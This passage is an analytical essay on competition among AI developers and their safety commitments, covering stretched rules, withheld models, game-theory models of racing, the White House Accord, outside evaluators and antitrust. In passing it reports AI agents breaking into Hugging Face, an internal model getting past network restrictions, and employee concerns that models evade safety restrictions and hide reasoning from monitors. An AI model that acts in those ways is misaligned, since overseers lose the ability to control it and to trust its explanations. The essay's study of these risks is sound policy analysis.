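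Companies could restart the spiral by underestimating each other's safeguards. For example, two companies might start with equal safeguards and take turns adjusting them. If each thinks the other's are 10 percent weaker than they are, and sets its own just above that estimate, then after ten adjustments the safeguards will have about a third of their original strength, and each company will believe it is the more careful one.

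Williams and colleagues analysed written policies, so their brief shows what companies have allowed themselves to do, not whether any has lowered a safeguard this way. They also point out that lowering one could be legally risky, because a company that adopted a safeguard and later dropped it would struggle to argue in court that it hadn't foreseen the danger.

### Rules that companies stretched

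Companies have been accused of stretching their rules more often than of invoking a clause about rivals. Gallagher works with the Midas Project, an industry critic that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, and she describes three cases.

In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

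In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not fully put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording of the requirement was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

That same month, Google released an improved version of its Deep Think system without publishing a new risk evaluation. A spokesperson first said that tests of an older model covered the release, and later said that Google had run additional tests. Gallagher suspects that the system ran on a new model, which Google announced a week later.

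The xAI case is the clearest because the company had set a numerical limit and its model exceeded it. The other two cases depend on disputed wording and on facts that only the companies know. Gallagher plausibly blames competition for all three, but a monopolist that judged its own compliance might also interpret its rules in its own favor.

### The case against stopping alone

The companies reply with the replacement argument, applied to a whole company. They say a developer that stops alone loses customers and influence over the technology to less careful developers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

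The pressure to abandon a safety commitment is strongest when keeping it would require a long pause and the developer's rivals are close and careless. A developer that stopped for a year could lose most of its revenue, since customers quickly move to newer models.

The argument is weaker for a pause of only a few weeks, and weaker still if the rivals are about as careful as the company that pauses. Google DeepMind made a version of this argument in its September 2025 framework, writing that some protections would be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applied them.

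Some people inside the industry agree that competition drives companies to take risks but don't think this excuses them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, although researchers had no reliable way to align their systems. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, blames the companies for the race. He argues that they could have avoided it by pressing governments to turn the companies' voluntary promises into law.

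### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic gave up business with the US Defense Department at about the time it rewrote its policy. The department wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, according to Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a risk to national security, which blocked it from Pentagon contracts.

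Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left the military broad freedom, including to surveil US citizens. If the critics are right, Anthropic's refusal had more effect on which company supplied the models than on how the government could use them.

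However, Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the following days. This is some of the best evidence that the public can reward restraint, even though the restraint mainly protected people who weren't Anthropic's customers. But the dispute was national news, and many of the people who downloaded Claude may have imagined themselves as targets of surveillance. Customers are unlikely to react this way when a developer shortens a safety test. Free downloads also bring in little money, and Anthropic depends far more on businesses that pay for usage.

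Anthropic's dispute with the government was expensive and lasted for months. A California court sided with the company, but in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Competition was only one reason Anthropic's restraint hurt it. A rival was ready to take its place, but the government, as the buyer, also wanted fewer limits and could damage the company's other business.

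### Models held back

In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It instead gave access to companies and organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair the flaws before criminals had similar tools. The magazine Reason praised the decision but noted that it also served Anthropic's interests, because it made the company look responsible and made the model harder for rivals to copy.

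OpenAI faced a similar choice in August, a few weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release.

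OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. New monitoring required about 20 percent more computing power for the work it covered, so a rival that skipped the monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less.

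Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in slowing down. A week after the Astra announcement, it published a 186-page report and said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore slowed down without any assurance that its closest rival would do the same, and didn't use the clause about rivals to avoid the delay.

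OpenAI's restraint was fairly brief. On September 1, less than four weeks after it first raised the alarm, it announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, with the strongest cybersecurity abilities limited to trusted testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to reassure governments while persuading investors that they were growing fast. OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an internal research model got past its network restrictions, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

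Developers can withhold a model for reasons other than caution. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work but that it had no plans to release. The company said it routinely trains such exploratory models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Such a model can still help build its successor, so withholding it may do little to slow a race for self-improving AI.

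The Chinese developer Moonshot made a different sacrifice in October 2026 when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot had to act before release because anyone who downloads a model can remove many of the safeguards added later.

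Moonshot gave up about a tenth of the score, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models on one independent ranking in early December. As with the 10 percent rule, whether this counts as restraint depends on the baseline. Moonshot showed restraint relative to the model it could have released, but it still made much greater hacking ability available to everyone than it had with the previous model, which scored only 33 percent.

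### Doubts inside the companies

Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report published on November 24. Many employees of the two companies doubted that the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

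The employees' two main worries were that reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn its reward by getting around safety restrictions, and that the most advanced models increasingly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. Such explanations undermine the test results that every framework relies on.

Some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic dismissed the concerns. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and warned that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

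By late November, the companies had not released these models, which is what a careful developer would do. The report therefore doesn't show that the commitments have failed. But it does show that the companies' managers will soon face a harder decision than they did in August, because an internal model earns no revenue from customers while rivals keep improving theirs.

### Imitation in both directions

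Safety frameworks spread partly by imitation. OpenAI published one within three months of Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Some companies later built biological-weapons filters similar to Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union then began to require frameworks by law. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit for this, and government pressure at the Seoul summit also helped, but the order of events supports its claim that it started a race to the top.

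Companies also seem to have copied one another's exceptions, though the evidence of copying is weaker here. Anthropic broadened its clause about rivals in October 2024, and five other companies had similar clauses within six months. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in the same month, and companies facing the same pressure could easily arrive at the same exception independently.

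The legal documents show both tendencies. Just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework for legal purposes and kept its more demanding practices in its voluntary one. More companies are now legally required to publish and follow a framework, but they can choose what it contains. California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

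Imitation among developers spread the parts of their safety frameworks that cost relatively little and reassure customers and governments, such as testing, disclosure and some filters. It also weakened the promise to stop development regardless of what rivals do, because a company that kept this promise could lose its place at the frontier.

The companies' conduct in 2026 was in some ways better than their written promises. Nine months after removing its general promise to pause, Anthropic delayed its next training run. OpenAI stopped training twice and began rewriting its framework, apparently to make it stricter. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the changes as part of a broader tightening, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. Still, both of its pauses followed incidents in which a model got past its restrictions,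 and the first incident publicly harmed another company. Such incidents probably did more to restrain the companies than the wording of any policy.

### What would decide it

Anthropic's revised policy now faces its first serious test. In an amended stock market filing on November 10, the company wrote that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, based on what it expects from future models. It has promised that if it is about to build a "highly capable" model and is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. That promise doesn't apply if OpenAI is close behind. Anthropic should therefore publish its own estimate of its lead, because the promise would mean very little if the company told investors that it was well ahead but told safety reviewers that it wasn't.

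The delayed training run will provide evidence as early as January. If Anthropic starts it after showing that its security has improved, the company will have remained cautious despite competition for at least one cycle. If it starts the run with the same problems unsolved, soon after a rival announces a better model, it will have given in to competitive pressure.

Outsiders should check whether OpenAI's new framework keeps the clause about rivals and all four of its conditions. If OpenAI ever uses the clause, they should ask for the evidence that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and check whether OpenAI restores its own once the rival strengthens its safeguards.

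The most informative event would be for a rival to release, with weaker safeguards, a model as strong as those Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding. Until then, nobody can tell whether the two companies are waiting for a solution or for someone else to release first. If they then released their own models within days, without new test results, that would be strong evidence that competition caused the release.

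## Would fewer competitors or common rules lower the risk?

If rivalry pushes AI developers to take risks, then having fewer rivals or a common rule that limits speed or risk for every developer should make development safer. How much either would help depends on why developers hurry and on what the public would lose if there were less competition.

### Two causes of a race

The economist Li Gan tries to quantify this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan's model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each divide their computing power among customers, safety research, which always gets 5 percent, and research that makes models more capable. A company that puts more computing power into capability research finishes sooner but leaves its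 safety researchers less time to learn how to control what it builds. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

A company that finishes a month earlier receives its profits sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent of what it stands to gain. It also has a better chance of beating its rivals to commercial leadership, which is worth another 2.5 percent. Waiting a month therefore costs it 2.75 percent of that gain.

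Waiting also makes a catastrophe less likely, but two thirds of that benefit goes to the other companies. A company that counts only its own profits will wait only if the benefit to all three totals at least 8.25 percent, three times its own cost. Under a common rule, all three would wait together, so no company's odds of winning would change. Each would also benefit from the others' caution, so a month's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger by as little as 0.25 percent.

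When the companies race, each puts half of its computing power into capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits the companies best, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. Gan also removes each cause of the race separately, and repeats the exercise for a less dangerous world in which racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. The paper's results imply these chances:

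| What changes | More dangerous world | Less dangerous world |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the companies race | 75% | 25% |
| The prize no longer rewards speed | 12% | 10% |
| Each company counts all the danger it adds | 33% | 8% |
| A common rule removes both causes | 6% | 4% |

Taking away the reward for speed, or making each company count the harm it does to the others, removes more than half of the danger on its own, because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed, including its better odds of winning, were three times as large. Taking away the reward for speed is the more effective change in the more dangerous scenario, but making companies count the harm is slightly more effective in the less dangerous one.

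None of these figures is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability. Gan then calculated that, for companies to do so, a one-year lead would have to multiply a company's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5. The model therefore can't show that a prize drives real companies. If racing carries less than about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, no reward for speed is consistent with the model's assumptions. In surveys, AI researchers typically put the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent, though the questions aren't specifically about a race at full speed.

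Subject to that caution, acting alone is much less effective in the model than a common rule. If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. If the prize is small compared with what every company would earn anyway, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

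The companies would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published everything it learned about capability. No company could then get ahead, and any that sped up would bring both the profits and the danger closer for everyone. But publication would have to be complete and immediate, since even a short delay would give the discoverer a head start. It would also give the findings to foreign rivals and criminals, whom the model leaves out.

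### One company instead of three

In Gan's more dangerous world, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies racing and 81 percent with four or five. A single company would choose the pace that the common rule sets, because it would have no rival to beat. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found that dividing the same resources among more firms makes AI more dangerous, although Polborn's earlier model suggests that two rivals are the worst case.

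A real merger would be less reassuring than Gan's model suggests. In the model, each company has the same number of chips however many rivals it has, but a merged company would own both companies' chips and could use them to go faster.

The 6 percent is also best only for the companies, whose calculation leaves out everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. A monopolist, or a group of companies that set their own common rule, would therefore still go faster than the public would want.

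### Holding back without a rule

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two AI companies would slow down without anyone forcing them. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, more slowly than AI could at full speed. A disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen only once the best AI gets ahead of safety research.

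Suppose that safety research advances half as fast as AI could, and that a company that develops at full speed for a year raises its own profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 15. If both race, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 2.5 percent. With these invented numbers and a constant risk of disaster whenever AI is ahead, the model gives three outcomes:

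| Yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Race |
| 2.5% to 10% | Race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Hold back |

When the risk is below 2.5 percent, the extra growth from racing outweighs it. Above 10 percent, a company in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. Between these thresholds, each company can hold back because it knows the other would respond to any cheating by racing. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a company then gains less by getting ahead of it. If safety advanced at 80 percent of AI's top speed, the thresholds would fall to 1 and 4 percent.

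This is more hopeful than the simple prisoner's dilemma, but it assumes that the companies start out even and that safety research has kept up. If safety research is already far behind, waiting for it to catch up takes so long that the leader prefers to keep racing. Many people who called for a slowdown in 2026 believed that it had already fallen behind.

Restraint also depends on whether companies can see each other's progress. Developers use models internally before releasing them, so a company could race in secret and build a lead that it would keep after its rival found out. In the example, if the risk is 3 percent a year and the companies discount future profits by 10 percent a year, they can both hold back as long as each would discover the other's cheating within about 11 months. If the risk is 2.6 percent, they would have to discover it within about two months. In *Racing to Ruin*,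 companies can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, so they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out for the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies could solve this problem by revealing progress before release. At almost the same time, Anthropic promised to let such evaluators in.

### The calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *'Violates antitrust laws'*).

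Amodei's essay followed on September 12. He had not thought slowing down made much sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act on their own for long, according to Business Standard. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier developer would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
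- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a "speed limit" on self-improving AI or even a full pause.

Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators access. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets outsiders check the company's conduct but doesn't slow it down, and that every step that would slow it down depended on others. Gan's model would predict this, since a company that slows down alone gives up its chance at the prize and removes little of the danger.

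Within a day, the heads of the three main rivals had agreed. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed to the "right path forward". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He wrote that progress would still be rapid, but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI saw themselves as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither would slow down without assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. He also notes that AI stocks fell that week. A falling share price can make a slowdown expensive even if every rival joins in, and a common rule wouldn't remove that pressure. Altman nevertheless said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing.

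President Trump called the prospect of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

### The White House Accord

Two weeks later, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that each company agreed to set up:

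- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

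Gan concludes that the Accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much by speeding up. Audits could still reduce the risk if they led companies to do more safety research. In Gan's more dangerous scenario, raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. The companies respond by racing faster, which limits the reduction. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent. But Gan's model doesn't measure how well an audit catches mistakes, and an audit that stopped AI models from breaking into other companies' systems would be valuable however fast the companies were racing.

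Anthropic's conduct also suggests that the Accord did not remove the reward for being first. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz repeats a critic's list of complaints, one of which is that the company said after the signing that "you can't do safety from second place". But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he reads Amodei as admitting that a company can still lead a race to the top from second place. If Amodei is right, Anthropic has less reason to insist on staying ahead.

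### What the companies have carried out

Anthropic began to keep its promise in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

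These terms are fairly strong, particularly since both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what evaluators could publish. But other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic also chose the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they do other significant business. The history of credit ratings supports their argument, since rating agencies had a reason to please the companies that paid them.

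On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, the Accord gave OpenAI a way to back away from that pledge by meeting a weaker shared commitment.

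Even METR's access may not be enough for the purpose that Fudenberg and Koh describe. A company that holds back needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same, but an evaluator can tell it only what those rivals let the evaluator publish. Evaluators could get around this by certifying that a company had stayed within an agreed limit, without revealing how its models work, but the companies have not yet agreed on a limit.

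Anthropic has since gone further on its own. Besides delaying its next training run, it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and began moving over 100 more. It is also testing a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security research but not to make the next generation more capable. This slows the company a little when a race for self-improving AI would reward speed. Amodei describes such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

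### The case against less competition

The strongest objection to having fewer competitors, or to letting them set their own limits, is that a few companies would gain too much power. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied to Amodei's September essay that a handful of powerful companies in one country would decide how fast the technology should advance. If AI is as consequential as they say, he argued, its rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". A safe AI that does what its owner wants could still do great harm if the owner answered to nobody. Gan's model leaves out this danger, so it makes a monopoly look better than it would be.

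Rivals also check one another. When several companies publish test results, a buyer or journalist can compare them and ask why one model misbehaves more than another. Musk has suggested that developers should let competitors examine their models before release. Employees who object to a company's conduct can join a rival or start their own company, as Amodei did when he left OpenAI, but if there were only one developer, a safety researcher who resigned would have to leave the field.

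Critics also suspect the established companies of wanting rules that protect them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large companies can afford heavy regulation, and that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. It also questions the independence of the evaluator METR. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties don't show that METR has been lenient, but they are a reason to want several evaluators with different backers.

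Some evidence supports the suspicion about rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy after the White House discussed rules for frontier models privately with the largest companies. A bill drafted by Anthropic that leaked in October would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei has since said that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants the rules to apply only to frontier companies, which would spare most newcomers the cost of complying until they caught up.

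A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, so self-interest doesn't make a rule bad. The useful test is whether the rule would bind the company that proposes it. For example, a limit on how quickly anyone may use a new model to build its successor would restrict Anthropic at least as much as its smaller rivals, while an expensive licence required of every newcomer would mostly hurt newcomers.

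Foreign rivals are a problem even for a well-designed American rule. The best open Chinese models are only months behind, and in Gan's model the common rule lengthens the dangerous period by more than four years. The American lead would not last that long unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Amodei also wants stricter controls on chip exports and on training new models on the answers of American ones. These controls might slow Chinese developers somewhat without an agreement, but they make an agreement harder to reach. Tom's Hardware quotes China Daily, a state newspaper, as saying that a global framework without China "is not quite global".

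Amodei answers that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. This is plausible for a delay of weeks but much less so for a delay of years.

An international limit would also be hard to verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that the Cold War treaties Amodei cites as a model limited missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. In 1963, governments banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because they couldn't detect underground tests from a distance. By the same reasoning, countries may agree on pre-release testing of models long before they can agree on how fast to improve them.

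### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to produce less, so it may forbid AI developers from agreeing to slow down together. A developer can legally slow down alone, but in a race it would lose ground to its competitors.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the developers on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They rely largely on public statements the companies' leaders made on September 12. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down for safety on its own, but they call a joint slowdown a "shortcut".

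To win, the subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and four executives' praise for the same essay does not necessarily prove that. Still, the case shows how the law can leave out an externality. The subscribers would get better models sooner if the companies raced, but everyone would be exposed to the danger. A court that considered only what customers lost from a slowdown would therefore miss most of its benefit.

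Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". This would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety.

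Both men may be right, because they seem to have different activities in mind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the forms that cooperation could take. Companies could test each other's models, report accidents to one another, exchange safety methods, share computing power for safety work, set technical standards, or agree to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. An agreement to pause is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent than accident reporting is, because only the pause reduces what companies sell. Companies that report accidents to rivals would still have to avoid sharing commercial secrets.

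Felstead argues that fear of antitrust law can stop AI developers from cooperating even where the law would allow it. Until 2024, American regulators offered published guidelines on how competitors could work together. Felstead proposes that Congress protect safety cooperation with laws modelled on those for joint research and information sharing, and that regulators explain what they will permit. The joint research law requires courts to weigh a qualifying project's benefits against its harm to competition, instead of condemning it automatically.

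Anthropic had asked for such an explanation in a 2024 submission to a US government agency, which Felstead quotes. Guidance from regulators is a sensible starting point for tests, standards and accident reports, since it can make companies less afraid of lawful cooperation without protecting agreements on prices. It would probably not be enough for a joint limit on speed, because private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers can sue regardless of what regulators say they intend to do.

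A limit set by law would avoid most of these difficulties. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other, and the public has some say over the limit through its representatives. The law would also bind a developer that refused to cooperate. In November, Amodei argued that the rules should be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

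### Which cause each remedy removes

A merger, a joint limit, liability and audits act on different causes of risk.

| Remedy | Reward for arriving first | Danger that companies ignore | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Disappears if only one company is left | The merged company counts harm to its former rivals, but not to the public | Concentrates power and removes outside comparisons |
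| Joint limit | Disappears while everyone complies | Companies count harm to one another, but to the public only if a government sets the limit | Secret cheating and foreign rivals |
| Liability | Stays | Shrinks as the company pays for more of the harm | No company can pay for a catastrophe |
| Audits | Stays | Stays, unless a bad result costs the company something | Access and independence |

In the models, a merger and a joint limit remove the reward for speed in the same way. But a government can tighten, relax or repeal a limit, while it is very hard to break up a company once much of the economy runs on its products. A limit also leaves several companies to compete on price, reliability and service. It is therefore the better option, if someone can enforce it.

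Liability addresses the danger that companies ignore, including harm to the public, which a limit designed by the companies would leave out. In Gan's less dangerous world, making each company account for all the danger it adds to the others lowers the risk slightly more than abolishing the prize does. Real liability would lower it less, because a company can't pay more than it has. But liability requires no agreement between rivals and no estimate of how fast they should go, so it is the easier remedy for ordinary accidents.

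Audits remove neither cause by themselves and are most useful in support of the other remedies. A court can assign blame more easily if an evaluator recorded what a company knew, and a limit on speed has little effect unless someone can examine a model before its release.

Amodei's November proposals for a law combine all of these except the merger. Even companies that followed the rules would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, audits would be compulsory, and an authority could block a dangerous model. The proposals would also impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successor, except in safety work. If a company trained four such models during Gan's dangerous period, a 90-day wait after each would add about a year. In the more dangerous world, the best common rule that adds at most a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from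 75 to 47 percent. That would be a large improvement for a modest delay, but if the companies could all agree to wait longer, they would choose a delay that lowers the chance to 6 percent.
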